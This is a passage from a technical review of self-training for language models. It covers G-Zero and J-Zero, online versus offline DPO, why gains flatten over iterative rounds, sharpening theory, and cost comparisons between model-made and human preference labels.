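The first penalty applies to hints over 200 characters, and a 300-character hint loses 0.03. That is substantial, since the average δ of the training pairs was only about 0.04 to 0.06, depending on the question type. The second is the same repetition penalty as in R-Zero, where $C$ is the group of similarly worded questions that contains $q$ and $B$ is the whole batch. Output without a proper question and hint gets −1, and the repetition penalty still applies.

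G-Zero trains the question writer to seek a high δ, but then discards the half of the resulting pairs with the highest δ. A hint with a very high δ may have revealed the solution, and the hinted answer may be so unlike anything the answerer would write unaided that training on it becomes unstable. Other filters remove chosen answers that are repetitive or more than 2.5 times as long as the rejected ones. About 730 pairs remained for the first round on Qwen3 8B, which is very few for this field.

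Huang and colleagues tried other ways of choosing the pairs. The instruction column averages four versions of the IFEval test, and the mathematics column covers two years of the AIME competition.

| Pairs kept after one round | Chat | Instructions | Mathematics | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 8.94 | 52.78 | 8.81 | 33.95 |
| Lower half by δ | 9.07 | 53.03 | 11.78 | 34.96 |
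| Middle 60% | 9.07 | 51.82 | 12.54 | 34.40 |
| Upper half | 9.68 | 51.97 | 10.37 | 34.04 |
| All | 9.10 | 53.08 | 10.58 | 34.65 |

Training on the half of the pairs with lower δ worked best, but it beat no filtering by only 0.3 points. Training on the upper half alone brought almost no average gain, which fits the suspicion that high-δ pairs are poor training data.

Two rounds of G-Zero raised the average score from 33.95 to 35.43 for Qwen3 8B and from 42.77 to 43.90 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. These gains are modest, and the average hides differences between tasks because four of its seven scores come from IFEval. Qwen's chat win rate fell from 8.9% to 8.5%, although more than 70% of the training pairs were about advice, writing or miscellaneous requests. Its clearest gain was in mathematics, where its score on the 2025 AIME rose from 7.2% to 12.4%, or between one and two extra problems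 out of 30. Llama improved most in chat, where its win rate rose from 24.1% to 27.9%. R-Zero, the comparison method, beat G-Zero on Qwen's mathematics scores but lowered the overall average of both models.

Huang and colleagues conclude that Qwen3 8B learned logical depth from open-ended tasks and applied it to mathematics. A simpler explanation is that Qwen3 8B, a base model, partly learned the expected answer format, as may also have happened in *Self-Questioning Language Models*.

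Huang and colleagues don't report checking whether the hinted answers are better. The paper proves that at least one of the rounds will yield a model close to the best possible one, but the proof assumes that the questions cover enough ground and that wrong labels don't pile up where data is scarce. It therefore doesn't establish that the labels are good enough. The filter also keeps pairs with a δ near zero, where the hint made almost no difference and the label is close to arbitrary. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this adds some noise. The gains may be small because the labels are weak or because there are so few pairs, and the experiments can't separate the two.

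### Training a judge on pairs with a known order

*J-Zero* instead uses its pairs to train a judge, and the answerer then learns from the judge's scores through GRPO. Because the judge never labels its own training data, the system avoids the growing bias seen in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*.

The question writer and the answerer begin as copies of one base model, Qwen3 in its 4B or 8B version. The judge is a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model that already had its own preference training. A round goes as follows:

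1. The question writer trains for five steps. The judge scores the answerer's attempts between 0 and 1, and the question writer earns 1 minus their average, less a penalty for repetition. A question with an average score of 0.3 thus earns 0.7 before the penalty.
2. The question writer then stays fixed and produces a larger pool of questions. The system keeps those on which the scores vary most, and the answerer trains on them for 15 steps.
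3. The judge trains for eight steps on new preference pairs, half of them role pairs and half subtask pairs.

In a role pair, the question writer and the answerer both answer the same question. The answerer's version becomes the chosen one because training has rewarded the answerer for good answers and the question writer only for hard questions.

To make a subtask pair, the question writer splits a task into three to five parts, the answerer answers each part, and the question writer combines the results. The pair marks the combined answer as better than the answerer's single attempt at the whole task. For a week-long family trip to Paris, the parts were transport from New York, hotels, daily activities, restaurants and the layout of the itinerary. These pairs are meant to give the judge examples of answers that are better than the answerer can yet write in a single attempt, so that the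 judge doesn't fall behind as the answerer improves.

The researchers had Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, compare the answers in both kinds of pair in every round, which is the most thorough test of the labels in any of these systems. In the first round, the chosen answer won 87.9% of the decided comparisons for role pairs but only 21.1% for subtask pairs, so most subtask labels were the wrong way round. Since the two kinds make up equal shares of the training data, only about 55% of all the labels were right.

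The subtask pairs were less than 50% accurate for the first three rounds, passed 50% in the fourth, and later reached 70% to 80%. Splitting a task apparently helps only once the answerer can handle the parts and the question writer can put them back together. Over the same period, the accuracy of the role pairs fell to about 66%. The paper attributes this drop to harder questions, which both models struggle with. Overall accuracy in later rounds was therefore around 70%, similar to the agreement between two human labellers in the InstructGPT project.

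The table gives average scores on tests with checkable answers (mathematics, general reasoning and instruction following) and on open-ended tests (chat and creative writing). "Frozen judge" is J-Zero without the third step.

| | 4B, checkable | 4B, open-ended | 8B, checkable | 8B, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.9 | 9.6 | 50.7 | 13.2 |
| G-Zero | 47.4 | 10.9 | 53.1 | 15.3 |
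| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 | 55.0 | 15.5 |
| J-Zero, frozen judge | 52.7 | 16.4 | Not reported | Not reported |
| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 | 58.6 | 23.4 |

Averaged over the two model sizes, J-Zero beat R-Zero, the stronger baseline, by 4.2 points on checkable tests and 8.0 points on open-ended ones. With the 4B model, it improved in each of ten rounds, while R-Zero and G-Zero peaked after two. For every method, the researchers used the same benchmark scores to decide when to stop, which somewhat inflates the scores of all the trained models.

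In the frozen-judge run, which didn't use the self-made pairs, the 4B model still gained 7.8 of the 9.5 points on checkable tests and 6.8 of the 11.2 points on open-ended ones. Most of the improvement therefore came from training against a good reward model on self-written questions. That reward model also accounts for a large part of the lead over G-Zero and R-Zero, neither of which has one.

The self-made pairs added the rest, mainly in open-ended tasks and in later rounds. The run with a frozen judge did about as well as the full system for the first three rounds, then levelled off. This fits the label check well, since the subtask labels become more often right than wrong at about the point where the two runs diverge. Leaving out the subtask pairs lowered the 4B model's overall score by 1.6 points, compared with 1.0 for leaving out the role pairs.

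The judge also improved on RM-Bench, an outside set of answer pairs with known labels, where its accuracy rose from 92.6% to 94.0% over the ten rounds. The gain was largest, from 85.1% to 89.9%, on pairs where the worse answer has the more elaborate style. On pairs where the better answer has the more elaborate style, accuracy fell slightly, from 97.4% to 96.7%. The judge apparently came to rely a little less on style, which is the most damaging bias when a model learns from its own scores. The bad labels of the early rounds did no visible harm, perhaps because each round trains the judge on only about 500 pairs.

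It is uncertain how far these results carry over to other models. When Llama 3.2 3B Instruct both wrote and answered the questions, J-Zero training improved its scores by only 1.9 points on checkable tests and 0.4 on open-ended ones. The open-ended scores also depend heavily on which model grades them. The G-Zero and J-Zero papers use different graders, and the untrained Qwen3 8B scores 8.9% on AlpacaEval in the G-Zero paper and 12.9% in the J-Zero paper. G-Zero training lowered that score slightly in the G-Zero paper and raised it to 18.4% in the J-Zero paper.

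## Why train in rounds, and how many rounds help?

Most self-training systems don't generate all their preference pairs at the start, because pairs go out of date. After each round of training, the updated policy writes new answers, and the system trains on pairs made from those. In the onion example, training raises the probability of a full explanation relative to that of a story about a grandmother's kitchen. Once the policy no longer tells such stories, it can learn little more from that pair. If it has meanwhile started to recommend a remedy that doesn't work, more training on the old pairs can't target that mistake, because none of them contains it.

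### How far a policy moves from its data

*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways a fixed dataset fails to match the policy. Often another model wrote the answers, so they differ from the policy's own before training begins. The policy then changes during training, which widens the mismatch. A fixed dataset written by the policy itself avoids the initial mismatch, but the policy still moves away from it during training.

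Training can move a model far from where it started. In their paper on general preference models, Ye and colleagues cite a reinforcement learning run in which the average answer became more than $e^{25}$ times (about 70 billion times) as likely as under the starting model. Making each token of a 100-token answer just 28% more likely makes the whole answer tens of billions of times more likely. The starting model would almost never have written such answers, so a dataset collected from it contains hardly any evidence about how good they are. The gap can be even larger when the answers come from a different model. When Ye and colleagues compared two chat models from the same family, Gemma 7B and Gemma 2B, the average difference in log-probability was 456.

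### Fresh pairs against fixed ones

Guo and colleagues tested a fully online version of DPO. At every update, the current policy generated two answers, and a larger model, PaLM 2-L, picked the better one. They compared it with an offline model, trained with ordinary DPO on an existing dataset of human preferences. Human raters preferred the online model's summaries 64% of the time and the offline model's 8% of the time, with the rest tied. On requests for help the figures were 59% and 20%, and on a test of harmlessness 60% and 4%. The offline model also overfitted, and its win rate in summarisation dropped sharply after about 3,500 updates, while the online model's kept rising.

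Humans labeled the offline pairs and PaLM 2-L labeled the online pairs, so these results don't show that using fresh pairs made the difference.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) removed this problem in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model to stand in for human judgement and used it to label four existing datasets. The offline policy trained directly on these pairs. For the online policy, the researchers used the same pairs to train a smaller preference model, which then labelled the policy's fresh answers. The online policy therefore had no extra information about the large model's preferences. Even so, it generally won more comparisons at a given distance from the starting model, and its best result was higher on all four datasets.

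To find out why, they saved every pair from an online run and trained a new policy on the same pairs, with the same labels, in random order. On three of the four datasets, this policy did little better than one trained on the original offline data. A pair apparently helps most when the policy being trained is close to the version that generated the answers. Light shuffling did no harm, so the match doesn't have to be exact.

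Training offline on better answers didn't solve the problem either. Tang and colleagues built a fixed dataset from the finished online policy's answers, but a policy trained on it improved only slightly over its starting point. Answers from a model close to the starting policy worked better.

In their experiments, the offline policies ranked the dataset's pairs correctly 60% to 70% of the time. The online policies did so less than half the time but wrote better answers. On the new answers generated during online training, a separate preference model of the same size was generally more accurate than either kind of policy. A policy that writes better answers evidently isn't always better at ranking them, even though DPO uses one formula for both. This is a concern for methods that use a policy's implicit reward as the judge.

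Tang and colleagues used small models from an older family. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a newer test on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and varied how often the policy wrote new answers. A program checked the mathematics answers, and an outside reward model scored the chat answers.

| When the policy writes new answers | Math500 accuracy | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
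|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 47.4% | 27.3% | 21.3% |
| Only before training | 53.7% | 53.2% | 38.3% |
| Every 100 updates | 58.9% | Unstable | Unstable |
| Every 10 updates | 57.2% | 81.6% | 59.4% |
| Every 5 updates | Not reported | 78.7% | 60.7% |
| Every update | 58.7% | 83.1% | 60.1% |

The offline pairs in this test also came from the policy itself, so the comparison isolates the mismatch that grows between the pairs and the policy during training. That mismatch lowers scores by about 5 points in mathematics and 30 on AlpacaEval. Generating new answers every ten updates recovers nearly all of the lost points.

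A larger set of questions would probably have narrowed the gap between online and offline training in the chat results. The runs used only 1,000 questions for up to 1,500 updates, or about 47 passes, and an online run gets new answers on each pass while an offline run repeats the same pairs. The best chat model also got worse at mathematics, falling from 47.4% to 35.0% on Math500.

Offline training remains attractive when each answer takes a long time to produce. *OffSeeker* (2026) trains agents for long research tasks. The fine-tuned model attempts each task several times, the two best attempts are paired with the two worst, and DPO runs on about 21,000 pairs without further generation. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a compromise in which developers mix an older dataset with one batch of pairs that the policy generates before training. In both cases, some or all of the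 pairs come from the starting policy, and developers accept that these pairs will go out of date as the policy changes.

### Choosing the size and starting point of a round

If slightly old pairs are nearly as good as new ones, they don't need to be refreshed at every update, but a round can still be too long. The two rounds in Yuan and colleagues' original recipe took about 250 and 430 updates, longer than any interval that worked in Lanchantin and colleagues' test. The two differ in settings such as the learning rate, so this is only a hint that shorter rounds might have worked better in the original recipe.

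A second round of training can help more than adding data to the first. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2-Chat 70B on the roughly 7,500 training problems of GSM8K, which have known answers. The model wrote 30 solutions to each problem, from which the researchers made ten pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution. One round raised accuracy on new problems from 55.6% to 73.1%. Doubling the number of pairs in that round gave 74.8%, while a second round with fresh pairs gave 78.0%.

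Developers also have to decide what to do with earlier pairs. Pang and colleagues train each round on new pairs only. DICE, the method based on implicit rewards, fills half of each round with pairs from the original dataset to prevent forgetting. *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (Jia, 2026) keeps every pair, mainly to train a reward model, which it updates along with the policy. That is a sensible use for old pairs. The policy doesn't need more training to avoid mistakes it has stopped making, but the reward model still has to give those mistakes low scores, or the policy could return to them without penalty.

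The last choice is whether to continue from the latest model or go back to the first. Pang and colleagues continue, as Yuan and colleagues did, and use the latest model as the reference for DPO. This weakens the penalty for drift. In the ideal case, each round multiplies an answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so after $T$ rounds

$$\pi_T(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{(r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T)/\beta}$$

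where $r_t$ is the answer's score in round $t$. If the scores don't change, three rounds with $\beta = 0.1$ move the policy as far as one round with $\beta = 0.033$. Restarting from the first model, as SynPO does, keeps the total drift within the limit of a single round. But holding the reference model fixed while the policy continues can also cause trouble. In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs, it made a collapse in answer length more likely, and accuracy fell with it.

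The formula also suggests that one ideal round with a smaller $\beta$ could achieve the same result as several rounds with an unchanged judge. Real training falls short of this because it learns from only a few sampled answers. A later round samples from a better policy, so it can compare good answers that the first policy would almost never have produced.

### How can a model learn from its own judgement?

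When a program or an outside reward model supplies the labels, they give the policy new information, but when the policy judges itself, any new information has to come from the questions. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, argue that such self-training brings out knowledge the model already has but can't easily use. To find its most probable answer, a model would have to search an astronomical number of texts, but it can score any given answer in one pass. It may therefore recognise a good answer that it seldom writes.

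They call the resulting process sharpening. It covers any training that moves probability towards answers to which the model itself gives a high score. The score can be a written verdict, but their theory uses a simpler self-reward, the answer's log-probability under the model. Putting this into the formula for the best policy under a drift penalty gives

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

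With $\beta = 1$, training squares each probability and rescales the results so they add up to 1. The table shows this for two invented cases in which each answer is a single text.

| Question and answer | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 × 6: 102 (correct) | 40% | 57% | 84% | 99% |
| 17 × 6: each of three wrong results | 20% | 14% | 5% | 0.4% |
| Capital of Australia: Canberra (correct) | 40% | 38% | 29% | 14% |
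| Capital of Australia: Sydney | 50% | 60% | 71% | 86% |
| Capital of Australia: Melbourne | 10% | 2% | 0.1% | 0% |

The model starts with 40% accuracy on both questions. On the multiplication problem, its wrong answers are scattered, so the correct answer is the most likely one and soon becomes dominant. On the geography question, most of its wrong answers are the same, and training makes this common mistake nearly certain because the procedure has no way to detect that it is wrong.

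Huang and colleagues therefore needed evidence that real models resemble the multiplication case often enough. They sampled 50 answers per question from seven models on six tasks and kept the most probable one. This often beat greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step. They then trained some of the models on answers selected this way, and the trained models kept part of the improvement when generating only one answer.

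Pang and colleagues' experiment gives an idea of how much a model can know that its single answers don't show. Before training, Llama 2-Chat 70B solved 55.6% of the test problems with one answer each, and 70.7% when its most common result among 32 answers was used. Training that made the model always give its most common result would have gained about 15 points with no outside information. Four rounds of training with correct labels raised accuracy well beyond that, to 81.6%.

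Sharpening also requires the good answer to appear in the samples. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples must grow in proportion to the average of $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability of the model's top answer. If that answer appears once in a thousand attempts, a system that samples four answers per question will almost never produce it. They also prove that reinforcement learning can sometimes avoid this limit if it deliberately explores unusual answers.

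### Measuring what the judgement adds

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measure this by subtracting the accuracy of all a model's answers from the accuracy of the answers it approves. They call the difference the generation–verification gap.

Suppose a model writes 100 answers and 60 are right. When it judges them, it approves 45 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. About 82% of the approved answers are right, compared with 60% of all the answers, so the gap is 22 points. A policy that learned to write only answers like the approved ones would improve by that much. If the judge applied the same standard again, it would approve everything the new policy wrote, so the gap would be zero even though 18% of the answers would still be wrong.

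Song and colleagues measured the gap on several families of base models, with 128 answers to each question. On school mathematics, the smallest models solved some of the problems but had no positive gap under almost any judging method, so training them on their own judgments would have achieved nothing. Larger models did have a positive gap when they wrote a justification before giving a score. This gap, measured relative to the remaining room for improvement, grew with pretraining compute.

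The gap depends heavily on the task. On factual questions from Natural Questions, it stayed below 1 point for every model, including one with 72 billion parameters that answered 41% correctly. A model that can't produce a fact usually can't recognise it either, as in the geography example. On small sudoku puzzles, where checking is much easier than solving, the same 72-billion-parameter model solved 9% and had a gap of 17 points. Smaller models from the same family had almost no gap, perhaps because they couldn't check solutions reliably.

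This measure also separates learning from side effects. After one round of training, two of the models improved by more than their gap, and the extra gain came from putting answers in the required format.

### A guarantee for repeated rounds

Huang and colleagues' theory covers a single round. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends it to many. The self-reward is again the log-probability of the answer under the current model, rather than a written verdict, as in Yuan and colleagues' recipe, or an implicit reward, which compares the current model with an earlier one. Of the labels that Kim and colleagues compared, those based on log-probability alone worked worst.

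In each round of the theoretical procedure, the model answers $n$ questions twice, and a DPO-like loss fits the new policy to the difference in self-reward. The proof assumes that the model can represent the ideal policy for each round. It also assumes that the top answer to every question has a probability of at least $c$ in every round and leads the runner-up by at least $\gamma$ in log-probability. After $T$ rounds, with high probability,

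$$F_T \;\lesssim\; \frac{a + b_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,\sqrt{n}}, \qquad a = \sqrt{1/c}, \qquad b_T = \sqrt{\kappa_0}\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

Here $F_T$ is the share of questions on which the final model still gives its top answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. In $b_T$, $\kappa_0$ is the average of $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability the starting model gives its top answer, so $\kappa_0$ is large when these probabilities are low. The symbol $\lesssim$ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

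The term $b_T$ shrinks with every round, while $a$ stays the same. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds overcome a poor starting point, whereas a single round can fail if $\kappa_0$ is about as large as $n$. They argue that early rounds make the model consistent with itself, and that after that only the number of questions per round matters. They think this explains why gains are usually fast at first and then level off.

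The definitions allow less improvement from extra rounds than the formula suggests. Since $c$ is the lowest probability of a top answer in any round, including before training, $\kappa_0$ can't be larger than $1/c$. So $b_T$ never exceeds $a$, and any number of further rounds can at most halve the bound. The bound is also very weak for long answers. If a model gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability of 90%, the whole answer has a probability of about $7 \times 10^{-10}$. With $c$ that small and $\gamma\delta = 1$, the bound drops below 1 only with more than a billion questions per round.

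The theorem's larger limitation is that it guarantees confidence but not correctness, so a model that gives the wrong answer "Sydney" 99% of the time still satisfies it. Song and colleagues' measurements show that whether confidence leads to accuracy depends on the tasks and the model.

### Why the gains level off

Two or three rounds usually bring most of the benefit. Song and colleagues trained models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on the models' own verdicts, and the generation-verification gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds at every size. The conference version of Yuan and colleagues' paper adds a third round, which brought only half the gain of the second. SynPO's gains were shrinking by the fourth round. J-Zero kept improving for ten rounds, but it wrote new questions and retrained its judge each time.

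Progress also slows when the labels are right, so wrong labels can't be the whole explanation. In Pang and colleagues' experiment, which labeled answers by checking the final result, the gains over four rounds were 17.5, 4.9, 3.1 and 0.5 percentage points. This check can let faulty reasoning through, but it doesn't drift between rounds or become biased toward long answers. The researchers point out that every round used the same problems.

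With a fixed set of problems, the differences between answers shrink over the rounds. A problem gives a pair only if at least one of the 30 solutions is wrong. If the policy solves a problem 90% of the time, all 30 will be right about 4% of the time. At 99%, all 30 will be right about 74% of the time, so the problem usually yields no pair. Pang and colleagues raised the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.3 for the last two rounds, hoping to get enough wrong solutions. When the policy never solves a problem, it has no correct solution of its own to learn from, so they added the human-written one.

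Pang and colleagues also found that DPO alone reached 61.8% in the first round, compared with 73.1% when they added a term that directly raises the probability of the correct solution. Without that term, the correct solutions became less likely during training, which the DPO loss permits. Lanchantin and colleagues saw no benefit from the same term in their online runs, where this drop in probability was small.

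Falling diversity makes later rounds less useful too. Song and colleagues measured how often at least one of $k$ answers was correct. This share rose from round to round for small $k$ but fell for large $k$. The policy became more reliable on problems it often solved but lost some correct solutions it used to find occasionally. Sharpening would produce this pattern, just as it pushes Canberra from 40% to 14% in the example. Lanchantin and colleagues saw the policy's choice of next token become much more predictable in all their online mathematics runs, even though a program supplied the labels. They tried adding a reward for variety but couldn't keep it stable.

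Using a fixed judge also limits how many rounds help. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the preference model became less accurate as the policy moved away from the answers the preference model was trained on. As the policy moved further from the starting model, its true win rate first rose and then fell. Extra rounds against such a judge can therefore make the policy worse. Retraining the judge helps only if the new labels add information that the judge lacks, and most self-trained judges have improved little.

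Some researchers have tried to widen the search. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Exploring Language Models*, argue that a policy trained to maximise its reward keeps producing variations on answers that already score well, so random sampling may take a very long time to find something better. Their method, SELM, adds a term to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SELM}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

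Minimising the new term makes the reference model's typical answers less likely, which shifts probability to less familiar ones. The DPO term limits this shift by keeping the policy fitted to the preference pairs, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The idea comes from optimism under uncertainty. If two reward functions fit the known pairs equally well, the method favours the one with the higher maximum reward. The policy then tries answers that this function scores highly, and new labels show whether those scores were accurate.

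SELM ran for three rounds, each using a third of the UltraFeedback questions. For each question, the policy wrote one new answer, and PairRM ranked it alongside the dataset's two answers. The length-controlled win rate rose by 16.2 points for a fine-tuned Mistral 7B and by 11.8 for Llama 3 8B Instruct. These gains are measured against the starting models, so they include the effect of ordinary training in rounds. SELM also beat repeated DPO in direct comparisons, which is better evidence that exploration helps.

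Jia's method instead explores by training a second policy to write answers unlike those in the pairs collected so far, so that each new label is as informative as possible for the reward model. Both methods get their labels from outside the policy. Exploration would be riskier with a self-judging policy, because it is least likely to judge unfamiliar answers correctly.

It is also unclear how much active selection improves on random selection. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared the two in online DPO on recent models and found random selection hard to beat.

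## How much time and money does it save?

Each round needs thousands of fresh preference pairs. If people label them, someone has to pay the labellers and wait for them to finish. Papers on self-training often give this as a reason to have the model label the pairs instead, but they seldom report what that cost. Most published comparisons multiply list prices by an estimated workload. Actual measurements exist mainly for methods that speed up the computing.

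### What a human label costs

*RLAIF vs. RLHF*, by Lee and colleagues, made an early comparison in an appendix, estimating that a label costs $0.67 from a human and $0.06 from a model. The human figure is based on the price of Google's annotation service, about $0.11 per 50 words, and an average task of 304 words. The model figure is based on GPT-4's 2023 prices of $0.03 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.06 per 1,000 output tokens. Each judgement had 830 tokens of input and 61 of output, and each pair needed two judgements, one in each order. The labels in the experiments came from another model, PaLM 2, so neither figure is what those labels cost. The estimates also leave out the cost of training annotators and of setting up the model as a judge.

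The cost gap between human and AI labeling widens when there are many answers to compare. *HRLAIF* (2024) puts the cost of comparing all 36 pairs among nine answers at about ¥150 with human annotators and ¥0.32 with GPT-3.5.

Among more recent sources, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports the costs of a labelling effort with fewer than 20 trained annotators. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) estimates the cost of commissioning a preference dataset, based on an older project's spending on annotators. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) gives times for judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, and *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) gives them for long answers to deliberately difficult questions. *TS-Align* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) takes its figures for human annotation from the developers of AlpacaEval.

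| Source | Price per human label | Time per label |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, 2023 | $0.67 | Not reported |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2024 | $0.30 | 37 seconds |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2*, 2025 | $0.10 to $0.70 | 10 seconds to 5 minutes |
| *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, 2025 | Not reported | 419 seconds |
| *PERSONAJUDGE*, 2026 | Not reported | 56 to 57 seconds |
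| *Human or Synthetic?*, 2026 | $1.30 to $1.55 | Not reported |

Much of the difference in price probably comes from how long the task takes. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), people earned £9 an hour (about $12) for checking short TikTok comments for hate speech, and each label cost $0.083. At the same hourly pay, a comparison that takes 57 seconds would cost $0.19, and one that takes 419 seconds would cost $1.40.

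Paying for unusable responses raises the price further. Crowdworkers in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) cost $41 per 100 examples of a language task, but the researchers kept only some of the responses, so 100 usable examples cost $93. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* estimates that a human preference label costs about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10.

*Human or Synthetic?* puts the cost of a model-labelled pair at $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summarisation at current commercial rates. This covers writing the answers with an 8-billion-parameter model and labelling them with a 32-billion-parameter one. By these figures, a human-labelled pair costs roughly 70 to 150 times as much.

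The difference in speed is even larger. Together, the annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, and the effort took about nine months. The 13-billion-parameter reward model that Zhang and colleagues timed handled 14.6 items a second, so it could do a week of that work in under four minutes.

### What one self-rewarding round costs

These prices don't apply directly to self-rewarding training, which uses many more judgements per pair. Yuan and colleagues call their judging step relatively cheap but give no price. Their first round produced 3,964 pairs. The model wrote four answers per question and judged each answer three times, so those pairs took at least 15,856 answers and 47,568 judgements. Including questions that produced no pair, the totals are about 20,000 answers and 60,000 judgements.

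A rough estimate of the cost needs several assumptions:

- A question has 50 tokens, and a token is about four characters long.
- The answers are as long as M1's on AlpacaEval, which averaged 1,092 characters, or about 270 tokens.
- The judging instructions take 400 tokens. Each verdict uses all of the 100 words it is allowed, which with the score makes about 140 tokens.
- The model runs on four L40S graphics processors (GPUs), which have enough memory for 70 billion parameters. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) gives a rental price of $1.75 an hour for each.
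- Together, the four GPUs read 2,000 tokens a second and write 500.

| Job | Number | Tokens read | Tokens written | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 20,000 | 1.0 million | 5.4 million | 3.1 | $22 |
| Judgements | 60,000 | 43.2 million | 8.4 million | 10.7 | $75 |
| Total | | 44.2 million | 13.8 million | 13.8 | $97 |

The two speeds are the least certain part of this estimate. As a check, 3,964 pairs would cost between $40 and $77 at the rates in *Human or Synthetic?*, which used smaller models and a different labelling procedure. The estimate leaves out the seed data, the writing of new questions, the tests used to decide when to stop, and the DPO training, which costs about the same whoever labels the pairs.

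The next table shows the same calculation for the second round, which used about 15,000 questions and M2's longer answers, and compares both rounds with the same number of human labels.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | 3,964 | 6,942 |
| Self-made pairs, estimated cost | $97 | $339 |
| Human labels at $0.10 to $0.70 | $396 to $2,775 | $694 to $4,859 |
| Human labels at $1.30 to $1.55 | $5,153 to $6,144 | $9,025 to $10,760 |
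| Self-made pairs, estimated time | 14 hours | 48 hours |
| Human labels at 2,000 to 3,000 a week | 1.3 to 2 weeks | 2.3 to 3.5 weeks |

In the first round, human labels would cost 4 to 63 times as much as running the model. If the GPUs ran at a tenth of the assumed speed, the cost of running the model would rise to about $970, which is less than a fifth of the highest estimate for human labels but more than twice the lowest.

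A self-made pair costs about 2.4 cents in the first round and 4.9 cents in the second. The cost doubles because more questions end in ties and the model writes and judges longer answers. People would also take longer to label longer answers, but they wouldn't need to read four answers three times each to produce one pair, as the model does.

The saving is a few thousand dollars per round, which matters to a student but would pay for at most a few weeks of an engineer's time. For a company, the shorter wait is probably worth more, since it can start the next round after a day or two instead of several weeks.

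The saving also depends on low token prices. At the 2023 GPT-4 prices that Lee and colleagues used, the first round's tokens would cost about $2,150. Getting the same number of labels from humans at $0.67 each would cost $2,656, so the repeated written judgements would eliminate most of the saving.

### Where the computing time goes

Judging accounts for 77% of the time in this estimate, because the model writes three verdicts on every answer and reads the instructions and the answer for each verdict. Implicit rewards need no written verdicts, so on the same assumptions they would cut the first round from 14 hours to about 5 and its cost from $97 to $34. The ranked pairing that Zhai and colleagues use also saves time by reducing the number of comparisons.

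Zhang and colleagues save time by using two judges. A small reward model picks the best and worst of 16 answers, and a much larger one decides which of the two is better. After two rounds, the trained model won 69.7% of comparisons with the original model, averaged over seven tests. It won 72.1% when the large judge did all the scoring and 66.9% when the small one did. The small judge was only about 1.6 times as fast as the large one, so the time saved looks modest for the quality lost.

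When a separate reward model scores the answers, scoring takes almost no time and generating the answers takes most of it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *OPTune*, timed online DPO on a 7-billion-parameter model with two answers per question. Generation took 71.8% of the time, scoring 0.1% and training 28.1%.

OPTune writes new answers only for the questions whose current answers score lowest and reuses the old answers for the rest. The researchers had noticed that 69% of one round's improvement in score came from the lower-scoring half of the questions. Part of that improvement may be luck, because a question that happened to get two poor answers will usually get better ones next time, even from an unchanged model.

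Replacing only half the answers saves half the generation time, or 36% of the total, which makes the whole process 1.56 times as fast. Replacing 70% makes it 1.27 times as fast. Which questions get new answers seems to matter less than reusing old answers. When OPTune replaced half the answers, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 15.6%, compared with 15.3% for replacing a random half and 15.4% for replacing all of them. OPTune beat random selection more clearly in direct comparisons judged by GPT-4.

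Generation and training normally take turns, which also wastes computing capacity because some GPUs are always idle. Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran both at once in *Asynchronous RLHF*. While most of the GPUs train the policy on one batch of answers, another GPU generates the next batch with a slightly older copy of the policy. Each job can also use software designed for it. With a 7-billion-parameter model, a specialised generation library generated answers 12 times as fast as a common training library.

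The drawback is that the policy always trains on slightly outdated answers. In these experiments, this did less harm to online DPO than to PPO and a related reinforcement learning method, and less to larger policies than to smaller ones. The table compares the speed and results of these methods with those of ordinary online training.

| Change | Model and task | Speed | Result, with the ordinary run in brackets |
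|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting 70% of the answers | Zephyr 7B, chat | 1.27 times | 16.5% win rate (15.4%) |
| Rewriting half of the answers | Zephyr 7B, chat | 1.56 times | 15.6% win rate (15.4%) |
| Generating while training | Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 1.62 times | 57.2% win rate (57.2%) |
| Generating while training | Rho 1B, school mathematics | 1.69 times | 52.6% accuracy (52.2%) |
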